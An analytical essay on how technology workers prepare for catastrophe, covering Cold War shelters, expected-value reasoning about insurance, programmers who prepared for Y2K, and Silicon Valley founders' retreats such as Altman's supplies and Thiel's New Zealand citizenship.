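# How technology workers prepare for catastrophe, and their ties to effective altruism and AI safety

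## Survivalism and catastrophic risk: the background

Survivalism, or prepping, means preparing to live through a disaster that cuts off normal supplies, services or order. A survivalist may store food and water, learn first aid, buy guns, or keep a second home far from any city. Americans have prepared in roughly these ways since the Cold War. From the 1990s on, some programmers, company founders, investors and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers did so too. They feared computer failures at the turn of the millennium, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some of them had ties to communities that study risks of global catastrophe.

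### From the pantry to the bunker

No sharp line separates a prepper from a household with spare batteries. Strochlic (2020), in *Disaster ‘prepping’ was once an American pastime. Today, it’s mainstream again*, found people ranging from New Yorkers with extra cans squeezed into studio apartments to wilderness experts with full bunkers. The Colorado Sun (2025), covering that state's first prepper expo, described homesteaders, off-gridders, survivalists and doomsday preppers who differed mostly in degree and all wanted to depend less on other people in an emergency.

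Chris Ellis, a US Army colonel who researches preppers, measures preparedness by the number of days a person could stay at home without publicly provided water, power or transportation. He calls anyone who reports 31 days or more a "resilient citizen". Reason (2024) reported figures showing that 14.9 million Americans qualified in 2020, and Ellis (2025) has since put the number above 20 million. Ellis explained the measure in The Prepared, a guidance website founded by John Ramey, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. Ramey's own definition of preppers, in The Week's *Ready for the apocalypse*, is more flattering: people "smart enough to be aware of what the world is like" who then do something about it.

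The cut-off at 31 days is arbitrary, and other definitions give very different totals. The consumer site Finder counted 72 percent of American adults, or 184.6 million people, as preppers, including the 27 percent who had answered "no" because they always keep survival items. Primal Survivor's *How Many Preppers and Survivalists are there in the USA?* draws on a 2023 panel of 3,000 adults and describes prepping as a mainstream movement for 57 percent of them. The average member of that panel could last one week without help, only four days longer than the three days for which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) asks every household to keep food and water.

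### Fallout shelters, retreats and preppers

The US government once did much of this preparation itself or told citizens how to do it. It set up an Office of Civilian Defense in 1941, and Strochlic recounts that for decades afterwards schools kept barrels of blankets, water containers and crackers in case of a Soviet attack. In May 1961, President Kennedy's *Special Message To Congress* (1961) proposed a long-range national program of fallout shelters, which protect people from radioactive dust but not from a direct hit. Two months later, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy announced on television that he was requesting money to mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings. "We owe that kind of insurance to our families," he said, according to the White House's *Text of the President's Report to the Nation* (1961).

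A private market for shelters sprang up within weeks. *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), by the historian Thomas Bishop, traces its rise and collapse. The Federal Housing Administration let families refinance their homes to pay for shelters costing up to $10,000. Between July and December, the number of approved regional distributors rose from 51 to 351, and thousands of other firms sold shelters without approval. A Las Vegas swimming pool company turned an old pool design upside down and sold it as a shelter. A Florida firm reminded heads of families that they already carried life insurance and asked what they had done about "LIFE ASSURANCE". By 1963 the market had collapsed, and an estimated 600 companies had filed for bankruptcy.

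Most families never bought a fallout shelter. One man wrote to the Office of Civil Defense that he saw no reason to buy "a tomb for the wife and kid". The Christian Science Monitor's *A house for Dr. Strangelove* describes a survey of Northampton residents in those years that found a great deal of anxiety but only one person who had built a shelter. Bishop attributes the refusals to distrust of the salesmen and a preference for communal over private protection. People also debated whether a family with a shelter was obliged to let unprepared neighbors in, according to Air & Space's *Dig Into the Nuclear Era’s Homegrown Fallout Shelters*.

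The next wave owed much less to the state. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, inflation, fuel shortages and fear of urban riots persuaded a number of mostly conservative and libertarian writers that a family should have a remote property to go to in a disaster, which they called a retreat. Mel Tappan, a Stanford graduate who had worked in finance, became the best-known advocate. He wrote *Survival Guns*, edited a newsletter on how to choose and equip a retreat, and moved to the Rogue River valley in southern Oregon. According to the magazine Rain, he chose the valley because it would be among the safest places in the country in a nuclear attack and was more than a tankful of gas from either Portland or San Francisco. Survivalists cared about that distance because they expected hungry crowds to drive out of the cities until they ran out of gas.

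Some readers followed Tappan to Oregon, but he complained that they included "too many doctors and lawyers" and too few plumbers, electricians and carpenters. The sociologist Richard Mitchell quotes the remark in *Dancing at Armageddon* (2002), along with a local realtor's fond memories of clients who had a million dollars or more to spend. Mitchell also describes a New England attorney who belonged to a survivalist interest group of about a hundred people within Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. She hoped to buy a farm with six or seven other families and build vacation houses there, which would immediately serve as a tax shelter and could later be used as a fallout shelter. Clever, well-paid professionals were therefore planning remote retreats in case of collapse decades before their counterparts in Silicon Valley.

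The word "prepper" came later. Sapiens' *For Preppers, the Apocalypse Is Just Another Disaster*, by an anthropologist who joined a St. Louis group in 2008, explains the change. "Survivalist" had become attached to racist and anti-government groups, and after the violence of the 1990s, including the Oklahoma City bombing, many people with no such politics wanted another name. They kept modest stores of food and water, enough for a few weeks to a few months, and worried mainly about storms, fires and power cuts. FEMA's poor handling of Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005 gave them a practical reason to prepare, since help might not come, and the COVID-19 pandemic later gave nearly everyone the same reason.

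### Catastrophic risk and the people who study it

Survivalists ask how a household gets through a disaster. A separate literature, on how humanity gets through one, uses two terms. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm people across the world. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but civilization might well recover from it. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died when it took power. The distinction matters for survivalists because stored food may carry a family through the pandemic but is no help against extinction, unless the people in shelters are the ones who keep humanity from dying out.

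Three overlapping groups took these risks seriously before most others did. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, took shape around 2010. Much of its early attention went to cheap ways to save lives in poor countries, and part of the movement now gives priority to existential risk. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website founded in 2009 by the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members care about sound reasoning, like to state their beliefs as numerical probabilities, and were early to worry about AI. The AI safety field does research and policy work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, and drew many of its first researchers from the other two.

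Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely need not buy a bunker. They may conclude that the best response is to work on preventing it, and that a private retreat is a distraction or worse. But the three groups encourage a habit of multiplying probabilities by stakes, which leads directly to the most common argument for preparing.

### The insurance argument

President Kennedy made an early version of the argument that preparing for catastrophe is a form of insurance. He told Congress that civil defense could not deter an attack or guarantee protection from blast, but that it was justified because wars also start through irrationality, miscalculation and accident. He called it insurance "we could never forgive ourselves for foregoing" if the worst happened. Half a century later, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman reportedly used the phrase "apocalypse insurance" for a retreat bought in case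 society breaks down.

Taken alone, Kennedy's line about forgiveness proves too much. It contains no probability, so it would justify a shelter against any disaster at all, however remote. But the same speech also conceded that "no insurance is cost-free" and left each citizen to judge whether this one was worth the money. Making that judgment requires expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On that footing preparation pays when

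*probability of the disaster × harm the preparation would avert > cost of the preparation.*

All the numbers in this example are invented. A couple fears a long breakdown of order and values each of their lives at $10 million. A month's supply of stored food and water costs $100 a year and would lower each partner's chance of dying in a breakdown by one percentage point. A retreat costs $20,000 a year and would lower that chance by 30 percentage points. If the breakdown comes, the stores avert an expected loss of $200,000 (0.01 × 2 × $10 million) and the retreat averts one of $6 million. The current value of each depends on how likely the breakdown is.

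| Chance of breakdown in a year (invented) | Expected yearly benefit of stores, cost $100 | Expected yearly benefit of retreat, cost $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20 | $600 |

The stores pay for themselves if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 2,000, and the retreat only if it is above 1 in 300. Some people do the same calculation in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. At a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000, the stores reduce each partner's risk by 10 micromorts a year and the retreat reduces it by 300. At $10 per micromort, these reductions are worth the same dollar amounts as before.

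The couple should therefore buy the retreat if the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 in 100, but not if it is 1 in 1,000. A fire insurer can look up how many houses burned last year, but nobody can do that for an event that has never happened. If the yearly chance had been 1 in 100 throughout the last eighty years, the probability of getting through them without a nuclear war would have been about 45 percent. At 1 in 1,000, it would have been about 92 percent. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore favor the lower figure by only about two to one, which is weak evidence for deciding whether to buy. The thirty-percentage-point figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that the couple leaves in time, that the road is open, and that nobody else has moved in.

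The argument is easier to accept in practice than on paper for two reasons. First, cheap measures are worthwhile over a much wider range of probabilities, and they also help in ordinary blackouts. Second, when a preparation has a peacetime use, only part of its price counts as the cost of insurance. Shelter salesmen relied on this in 1961, when a Chicago manufacturer advertised a $200 shelter as a year-round hobby room, or a den in which to escape the wife and kids. The same reasoning applies to the New England attorney's vacation houses. If the owners would have wanted the house anyway, its cost as insurance is close to zero, and almost any probability of catastrophe will justify it.

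### What preparation consists of

The technology workers whose preparations are on record combined four different things under the one heading.

The simplest preparation is a stock of food, water, medicine, masks and fuel. Another is a place to go, which may be a retreat in the countryside, a house abroad, or a friend's spare room outside the likely target area. Both can fit the insurance argument reasonably well, but a retreat is useful only if its owner leaves in time, whereas supplies can be used at home.

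Changes in money and life plans fit the idea of insurance less neatly. Holding extra cash is ordinary insurance. A person who stops saving for retirement because AI may end the world, or may make everyone rich, gains no protection and is betting on the forecast. If it is wrong, they will be old and short of money. People move easily between these categories. In a Santa Monica coffeehouse, Mitchell overheard two film executives go from talking about selling their shares to talking about buying land on a Mexican island within a few sentences.

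Some projects aim to save other people. A refuge is a protected place that would keep enough people alive for humanity to recover, whoever they are. A bioshelter, a sealed space with filtered air at slightly raised pressure to keep out airborne germs, can serve one family or many. A household weighing the expense counts only the lives of its own members. Someone who counts all of humanity, and perhaps its descendants, can assign an enormous value to the harm averted, so even a tiny chance of averting it seems to justify the expense. This reasoning attracts people concerned with existential risk to refuge projects, but it also makes the projects' estimates hard to check, since it can justify almost any budget.

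### The limits of the evidence

No known survey counts preppers among technology workers. The best American data come from FEMA's annual household survey, which Ellis uses. FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey* (2024) received 7,604 responses, which the agency reports by type of hazard and by groups such as people over 60 and people with disabilities. A year later, according to a summary of FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report*, supplies were common but few people could last more than two weeks without water or power. These data provide a baseline for the whole country but cannot show whether software engineers are better prepared than average.

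The remaining evidence is about individuals and comes from interviews, public posts, property records and court filings. People who give interviews about their bunkers are not a random sample of bunker owners, and the St. Louis anthropologist found that most preppers would rather not describe their supplies in detail. A public post is good evidence of what its author believed at the time, but much weaker evidence that they bought anything. A property record shows a purchase but not the motive, and the same building can be both a retreat and a vacation home. Court filings can reveal private plans, but only for people who end up in court. These sources can show that a particular founder or researcher prepared, and sometimes why, but not what share of technology workers prepare or whether programmers do so more often than Tappan's doctors and lawyers did.

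## Programmers who prepared for the year 2000

In the late 1990s, some American programmers bought land, generators and large stocks of food because they expected computers to fail on January 1, 2000. The fault they feared was called Y2K, for "year 2000". These programmers knew the faulty code firsthand. Some also put their forecasts in writing, and because the forecasts were tied to a specific date, they are easier to check than most predictions of catastrophe by technical insiders.

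### How two digits could stop a program

Memory was expensive in the early decades of computing, so programmers saved space by storing a year as two digits, such as 73 for 1973. They kept doing this after memory became cheaper. A program that puts 19 in front of every year treats 00 as 1900, which causes errors when it subtracts one year from another. For example, it calculates the age of someone born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but as 00 − 60 = −60 in 2000. The program may then cancel a pension, print nonsense or halt.

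*Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a magazine column for programmers, describes a real case in which a video store's computer recorded a tape as having been out since 1900 and charged a late fee of $91,250 (100 years of 365 days at $2.50 a day). Any clerk could see that the bill was absurd, but an error in a bank's books or a power station's controls might go unnoticed for longer.

People worried most that failures would spread. If a power station shut down, water pumps, telephone exchanges and gas stations could stop working too. If banks could not process payments, suppliers would go unpaid and trucks might stop delivering food. Embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment from vending machines to the power grid, made these failures seem harder to prevent, because nobody knew how many there were or which ones kept track of the date.

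eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* credits *Time Bomb 2000*, co-written by the software writer Edward Yourdon, with popularizing the argument that all systems were connected, so that a 10 percent chance of failure in one and a 15 percent chance in another combined into something worse. If the failures are independent, those figures give a 23.5 percent chance that at least one system fails. The chance of a failure rises quickly with more systems. If a town relies on 30 systems, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that all 30 keep working is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent.

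The arithmetic is correct, but 79 percent is the chance that at least one system in the town fails. To treat it as the chance that the town itself fails, a forecaster has to assume that every system is indispensable and that nobody can repair a failed one or work around it in time.

### Land, generators and dehydrated food

Scott Olmsted, a well-paid programmer, told CBS News that computers ran every system that brought people food, water, power and fuel. He and his wife Barbara expected blackouts, water shortages and panic. They had bought a generator, were buying a year's worth of dehydrated food, and had a remote place to go. Barbara said they would "head for the hills" if they saw social unrest.

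Rather than wait to see what would happen, Yourdon moved from New York City to rural New Mexico around the start of 1998. He had helped develop the structured design methods that many programmers learned in the 1970s. In March 1998 he wrote, in a passage quoted by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, that New York, Chicago, Atlanta and a dozen other cities would "resemble Beirut in January 2000", and that the US government as people knew it would fail when the date changed. He softened these predictions in October 1999.

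Programmers argued about the bug in newsgroups, the public discussion boards of the early internet. The main one was comp.software.year-2000, but some also joined misc.survivalism, which had existed for years and grew because of the bug. Salon's *Millennium bugging out* (1998) describes programmers, gun enthusiasts and hardened survivalists debating whether dog meat is edible, how to purify water and which sidearm to carry. They joked about "Cannibal Welfare Mutants", meaning violent refugees from the cities, much like the hungry crowds that Mel Tappan's readers had moved to Oregon to avoid. The programmers gave the group a new reason to expect collapse, but its list of preparations already included canned food, weapons, an independent power supply, and converting money into tangible assets.

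Some people also had land to sell. Bob Rutz, an engineer from Irvine, California, bought 700 acres in the Ozarks and offered three-acre lots for $25,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Seeking Y2K Getaway, Some Head for the Hills, in Ozarks*. He planned a buggy factory, a hospital, a goatherd and an airstrip, but would not say how many buyers he had found. Rutz may have been sincere, but he stood to earn more if more people shared his fears.

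Paloma O'Riley, a computer specialist, drew a different conclusion from the same forecast. She co-founded the Cassandra Project, which urged whole communities to prepare together. Utne Reader's *Y2K Back Cover* (2007) records her slogan as "The best security you have is a prepared neighbor." This makes some practical sense, because a family with the only full pantry on the street would have hungry neighbors. In *Individual Preparation for Y2K*, O'Riley also compared preparation to fire insurance, which people buy without proof that their house will burn. Her argument, like President Kennedy's version of it, justifies storing a few weeks of food more easily than selling a house.

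Yourdon partly agreed with her about neighbors. When activists accused him of abandoning eight million New Yorkers, he answered that the city's residents could read about Y2K for themselves. But he felt responsible for the people living near him, in part because his family's supplies would do little good if the neighbors had none.

### Why Yourdon expected the repairs to fail

Yourdon explained his reasoning in a May 1999 farewell essay, reprinted in *Ed Yourdon's "Sayonara" Gives Me Pause* (Atlee, 1999). He wrote that, according to 30 years of industry data, companies on average cancelled 25 percent of software projects and delivered another 15 percent late, and the finished systems had one defect for every thousand lines of code. He argued that small businesses, small towns and poor countries were too far behind to finish. He thought any miracle would have happened years earlier, and that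 managers could not order a last-minute recovery, because programming is thinking and the programmers were already thinking as hard as they could.

Using a track record in this way is good practice, and better than most of what people wrote about Y2K on either side, but ordinary software projects were a poor comparison. They build something new, their goals shift, and a manager who falls behind can usually move the deadline. Y2K repair was tedious, but the fault was simple, everyone knew what a correct result looked like, and nobody could move the date. Young's *Reflection on Y2K*, which drew on surveys of people who had done the work, found that even companies that started late usually finished in time.

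Other insiders expected very little to happen. A co-founder of the aviation site AVweb argued beforehand, in AVweb's *Why the Millennium Bug Won't Bite*, that financial systems had been handling dates after 2000 since the 1970s. The co-founder had spent 30 years in software, including three on credit card authorization for Visa. Norvig predicted in 1999 that disruptions would be "minimal to minor" and the money spent on upgrades would pay for itself within three years. People with extensive technical knowledge thus disagreed about whether to expect a collapse like Beirut's or a few misprinted bills.

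### January 1, 2000

The new year reached New Zealand and Australia first. The most serious failure reported there, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date. In the United States, *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) counted hundreds of faults, including late Medicare payments, double-billed credit cards, trouble with emergency call systems in several localities and a degraded spy satellite system. Technicians corrected most of them quickly, and none caused serious disruption.

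Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, including a little over $8 billion by the federal government, while the consultancy Gartner estimated $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion.

Yourdon had promised to reappear with "an appropriate mea culpa" if he was wrong. On January 1, he woke in Taos to working lights, a dial tone and a full inbox, and wrote a partial apology. In *Ed Yourdon's Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of Y2K*, Yourdon (2000) conceded that experts might have exaggerated the danger from embedded chips. He did not think they had exaggerated the danger from software, though he said it was too early to tell. He noted, correctly, that many operators had switched systems off or run them by hand overnight, and that some errors would surface only with the first payroll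 or at the end of a quarter. By June, in *Year 2000 Postmortem*, Yourdon (2000) thought it "safe to declare victory" over the bug.

He did not regret preparing. His family was delighted to escape a diet of tuna and rice, but he kept the food because winter storms in northern New Mexico sometimes cut the power, and he regretted the expense no more than that of his car insurance. This is a fair defense of storing food but a weaker defense of his move, which he had justified by predicting the ruin of a dozen cities.

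### Exaggerated danger or successful repairs

People who worked on the repairs tend to think the repairs worked. Thomas (2017), who ran a consultancy's international Y2K services and later audited the program for British air traffic control, writes that the quiet outcome persuaded the public that greedy consultants had invented the problem. The Senate committee judged that the spending had been necessary, given what witnesses had told it in 1998 and early 1999. The bug was real, since more than 70 percent of companies in surveys cited by the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion had already had Y2K glitches before the rollover.

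The view that repairs prevented a disaster is hard to reconcile with what happened in places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe, which had more urgent worries, mostly ignored the problem. A British business group advised travelers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong in any of these countries, or in the many small American firms that had made no preparations. The environmental writer Donella Meadows (2000) argued that the claim that repairs had saved everyone lost all credibility as midnight passed through Asia and Russia.

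Defenders of the repairs answered that such countries depended less on computers. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, said this to Barton of the New Zealand Herald after a market research firm claimed that the world had overspent by $70 billion. This is plausible for Vietnam, one of the countries Logan had in mind, but hard to believe of Italy. Quiggin adds that countries with older machines should have had more two-digit code. The Senate committee gave a better explanation, which was that late starters borrowed tools and lessons from those who had gone first, multinational companies fixed their local branches, and many operators just set their clocks back. Quiggin replies that if waiting and borrowing worked so well, Australia should have done the same.

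Governments may also have hidden some failures. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee found that 32 countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K center even though reliable news services had reported many there, and its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, told the Senate that people abroad were embarrassed. But officials could not have hidden a failure that stopped the food supply, so hidden glitches support the claim that the bug was widespread, not that it was about to bring down cities.

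Quiggin, an economist who had been publicly skeptical since 1998, thinks anyone could have worked this out by the middle of 1999. Gartner expected 35 percent of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle the next year's dates, and 65 percent during 2000. So there should have been about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

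That reasoning is slightly too simple. If critical failures occur independently and three were expected in 1999, there was still about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. An expected three in 1999 would also imply five or six in 2000. The early failures came mainly from accounting software, so they are weak evidence about machines that might misread the clock at midnight. Even so, five or six critical failures would be a serious problem for the engineers involved, but would not bring down a government.

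Programmers removed many errors from billing, payroll and banking software, and some of those errors would have been expensive. But the forecast of general collapse would have been wrong even without their work, because places that left much of it undone did not collapse. It is harder to say how much of the money was well spent. Quiggin would have fixed only a few critical systems in advance and repaired the rest when they broke, and he complains that no government ever seriously evaluated the costs and benefits.

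### What the insiders could see

The programmers who prepared were right that the code was faulty. Yourdon cited firms that checked software after its owners had repaired it and put it back into use. These firms still found 100 to 1,000 Y2K errors per million lines, and 30 to 40 percent of the errors looked moderate to serious. An outsider would not have known this and would have been alarmed to hear it.

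Programmers' knowledge of software errors was a poor guide to what would happen in 2000. Software has always been full of errors, and the organizations that rely on it have clerks who question a $91,250 late fee, operators who can run a plant by hand, and equipment designed to fail safely, such as crossing gates that drop when the power goes off. Programmers see the errors but seldom see all of these safeguards. The same limitation matters when judging forecasts by AI company staff, who know their own systems far better than they know the institutions that would have to respond.

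The forecasts were most wrong about embedded chips. Those made in late 1998 and early 1999 predicted that 2 to 3 percent would fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Yourdon had reasoned that there were so many chips that serious trouble would follow even if the optimistic estimates were ten times too high, but that margin for error was far too small.

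Experience could also mislead consultants. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* points out that companies call in a famous consultant when a project is in trouble, so after some years the consultant has seen few successful projects and stops believing that ordinary programmers can fix anything. This description fits Yourdon well, although the column does not criticize him by name.

Reassuring results also spread poorly. Quiggin observes that a manager who argued for waiting until systems failed would gain little by being right and would be blamed or sued if something broke. Nobody got into trouble for fixing too much. In a post from January 3, 2000, collected in *On This Day Pre-Y2K* (2000), a participant in comp.software.year-2000 insisted that they were not dumb. The poster had always known that Gary North, the most notorious alarmist, was "over the top", but had believed Gartner, the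 US Senate and the governments of four countries. The poster asked how many chemical plants had to find nothing before somebody called it off.

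## Founders and investors with retreats: what they said and what records show

The founders and investors who prepared for catastrophe in the 2010s had no date and often no particular event in mind. Nobody can check their forecasts as they could those of the programmers who prepared for Y2K, a single event with a known date, but some of what the founders and investors did can be checked. Most public knowledge of their preparations goes back to two articles in the New Yorker. Tad Friend's profile of Sam Altman appeared in October 2016, when Altman ran the startup incubator Y Combinator and had recently co-founded the AI company OpenAI. Evan Osnos's "Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich", published in January 2017, described executives and financiers who were storing food and buying places to hide.

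### Altman's supplies

Altman described his preparations to people from Shyp, a delivery startup, in remarks quoted by SFist (2016). He said his problem was that his friends talked about the end of the world when they got drunk. A Dutch laboratory had made the H5N1 bird flu virus far more contagious five years earlier, and Altman thought the chance of a lethal synthetic virus getting out within twenty years had become "nonzero". His friends also talked about an attack by AI and nuclear war over scarce resources. Altman said he tried not to dwell on it, but he had guns, gold, water, batteries, antibiotics, potassium iodide and Israeli army gas masks. He also had a big piece of land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to.

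Some of Altman's supplies suit the disasters he fears better than others. Potassium iodide would help in a nuclear war because it keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but they treat the bacterial infections that often follow viral ones. Most of the items cost very little for someone as rich as Altman, so a "nonzero" chance of disaster is reason enough to keep batteries and water, but it is a poor reason to buy land he wouldn't enjoy anyway.

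In Friend's summary, Altman's backup plan if a pandemic came was to fly with his friend Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, to Thiel's house in New Zealand. Later reports described the plan as Thiel's. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Thiel had told Altman he would escape there by private jet after a natural disaster or political breakdown, and Harrison Dupré (2025) wrote in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* that Thiel intended to flee there if society collapsed. Fortune (2023) also changed the feared scenarios, merging two of them into one in which AI uprisings cause nations to fight over resources.

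### What Osnos's interviewees feared and bought

In the Fresh Air radio interview *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, Osnos recalled asking a technology executive seated next to him on a plane which Silicon Valley story nobody was writing. The executive suggested survivalism. The people Osnos then spoke to named familiar dangers, such as an earthquake on the San Andreas Fault, a pandemic or civil unrest. They thought more about the aftermath than about which danger would come first.

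These executives also feared that people who lost their jobs to driverless cars and trucks might turn on the companies that had built the vehicles. Max Levchin, another co-founder of PayPal, told Osnos that his peers worried about "the pitchforks".

Steve Huffman, the chief executive of the discussion site Reddit, worried about a temporary collapse of government. He had surgery to correct his eyesight because he expected contact lenses to be unavailable after a breakdown. He also kept food, guns, ammunition and a couple of motorcycles for leaving town quickly. Antonio García Martínez, who had worked at Facebook, bought five acres on an island in the Pacific Northwest during the 2016 election campaign and brought in generators, solar panels and thousands of rounds of ammunition. He told Osnos that a society that loses its founding myth can descend into chaos. IMD's *What tech’s survivalist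 billionaires should be doing instead* reprints a remark from the New Yorker in which the head of an investment firm said he kept a fueled helicopter and had an underground bunker with an air filter.

Huffman's eye surgery shows how little an outsider could learn from records alone. Many people have the surgery because they are tired of glasses, and his hospital file would not show that he was thinking about the fall of the government. Better eyesight is also useful every day whether or not the government falls, which makes the surgery about the least wasteful preparation in Osnos's article.

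Justin Kan, who co-founded the streaming company Twitch, said a friend at a hedge fund called him after the election and argued that a home overseas would have a very high expected value if Donald Trump turned out to be a "fascist dictator". The friend made this insurance argument without saying how likely a dictatorship was. The call supports Osnos's observation that survivalism, long associated with libertarians and the right, now also had followers on the left.

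An unnamed chief executive of a multibillion-dollar company argued that food reaches the shelves through a supply chain that depends on GPS, that GPS depends to some degree on the internet, and that the internet depends on DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Edward Yourdon had reasoned in much the same way about Y2K, and both men left out repairs and workarounds. The link between GPS and the internet is also doubtful, because GPS receivers take their signals straight from satellites and can find a position without the internet.

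Osnos's interviewer, Terry Gross, asked how a private plane would reach a hideout if GPS had failed. Osnos answered that most of the people he had met expected order to decay slowly, so they would notice they no longer felt safe and leave while they could still travel. This plan depends on the owner leaving in time and on the pilot's loyalty. According to the introduction to Naked Capitalism's *Johnson* (2017), a former private equity partner noticed in Osnos's article that the preparers worried the pilot might fly his own family out and strand them, so they promised his relatives seats as well. Investors later asked the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff a similar question about armed guards.

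These people found one another discreetly. Osnos described private Facebook groups in which wealthy survivalists exchanged advice on gas masks and bunkers, and the man with the helicopter belonged to one. Others heard about prepping from a friend, as Kan did. Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn said that telling an acquaintance you were "buying a house in New Zealand" was a kind of wink, and that after the "Masonic handshake" the acquaintance might mention a broker who sold old missile silos. Because people who prepare introduce each other, a reporter who follows their introductions mostly meets more of them, and anyone who enters such a circle will soon overestimate how common the practice is.

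Osnos also met dissenters. Levchin said that when colleagues told him their plans for the apocalypse, he asked how much they had given to their local homeless shelter. Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog* and had watched Silicon Valley for forty years, had dabbled in survivalism in the 1970s and given it up. He had become more impressed by resilience: the United States had recovered from a deep recession, people had contained Ebola, and Japan had carried on after a tsunami and several nuclear meltdowns. These examples are a useful corrective to the chief executive's chain of dependencies because they show what people did when systems broke. However, each of these disasters left most of the world intact and able to help, and the preparers were worried about one that would not.

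### The guess that half of billionaires have insurance

In Osnos's article, Hoffman guessed that "fifty-plus percent" of Silicon Valley billionaires had a hideaway as apocalypse insurance. He compared the decision to buying a vacation home, and thought the owners got a "safety blanket" for something that scared them. Stacy (2026) reprints both the figure and the comparison in *THE BUNKER CLASS*, a personal newsletter.

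Hoffman knew many of these people, so his guess has some value. But he had not counted them, and his definition was very wide. A billionaire with a ranch in Montana counts as having a hideaway even if they have never thought about the end of the world, and most billionaires own a second home far from a city. The true share could be much higher than half if every remote house counts, or very low if only stocked shelters do. Hoffman compared hideaways with vacation homes to warn that the two are hard to separate, but later writers most often left out that part of his remarks.

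In early December 2026, almost ten years later, several Russian news outlets repeated the figure from an article in the German newspaper Bild. Life.ru's *Бункеры за миллионы, золото и билет на Марс* (2026) and *Bild*, a report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, credited Hoffman but did not date his estimate, so readers would naturally assume it was current. Петров's *Миллиардеры из Кремниевой долины строят бункеры на случай апокалипсиса* (2026), on the news site Vesti, attributed it only to "some estimates". Lenta.ru announced in its headline, *Появились данные о подготовке миллиардеров со всего мира к апокалипсису* (2026), that "data" had appeared on how billionaires were preparing.

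| Version | Who has prepared | What they have | Source and date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, January 2017 | "Fifty-plus percent" of Silicon Valley billionaires, as a guess | A hideaway, comparable to a vacation home | His own remark |
| Stacy, September 2026 | The same | The same, with the comparison | Hoffman, no date |
| Life.ru, December 2026 | More than half of Silicon Valley billionaires | A kind of apocalypse insurance | Hoffman, no date |
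| Говорит Москва, December 2026 | More than half of Silicon Valley billionaires | Secluded land or protected sites | Hoffman, no date |
| Петров, December 2026 | Every second Silicon Valley billionaire | Secluded land or a fortified site | "Some estimates", no date |
| Lenta.ru, December 2026 | Almost half of Silicon Valley entrepreneurs | Shelters they have built | Neither |

The last version is a far larger claim than Hoffman's. Silicon Valley has at most a few hundred billionaires but many thousands of entrepreneurs, most of whom could not afford a bunker, and buying a secluded house is not the same as building a shelter. Every December report relied on Bild, whose figure was Hoffman's old guess, though a reader who saw all of these reports in one week might think that several outlets had confirmed the figure.

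### Thiel in New Zealand

Days after Osnos's article appeared, the New Zealand Herald revealed that Peter Thiel had been a citizen of New Zealand since 2011 (Fortune, 2017). He seemed to be a famous example of what Hoffman had hinted at about the country. Thiel, also an early donor to AI safety research, has left a longer paper trail than anyone else in this history. The fullest account of it is *Citizen Thiel*, by the Herald reporter Nippert, which draws on hundreds of pages of official documents.

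Thiel first visited New Zealand as a tourist in 1995. In 2006 he obtained an investor visa by putting NZ$1 million in a term deposit at a bank branch in Whanganui. In late 2010 his lawyers delivered a letter in which he asked for citizenship and wrote that no other country "aligns more with my view of the future". He invested in Xero, a local accounting software company, met the prime minister and other ministers, and gave NZ$1 million to an earthquake appeal while officials were considering his request. A minister approved the request on June 30, 2011, under a rule for exceptional circumstances.

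Applicants for citizenship normally had to spend 1,350 days in New Zealand over five years, but Thiel had spent 12. His lawyers had made clear that he did not intend to live there, and according to official figures he was the only businessman in at least six years to become a citizen on such terms. A passport without residence could suit someone who might need the country one day, or an investor who liked its light regulation. Xero's founder, Rod Drury, attributed Thiel's interest to the regulation, but also counted him among the rich Americans who had been looking for a haven there since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

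Writers explaining Thiel's interest in New Zealand most often cite *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg. It predicted that digital money would allow rich, mobile people to escape taxes and choose among governments as customers choose among shops, and it recommended New Zealand as a base. Thiel clearly admired the book. His 2010 letter expresses similar ideas, and he wrote the preface to a new edition in 2020. But he wrote that preface nine years after becoming a New Zealand citizen, so it cannot show that the book was why he chose the country. The book's argument is also mainly about taxes and the decline of states, so someone could follow its advice without expecting a disaster.

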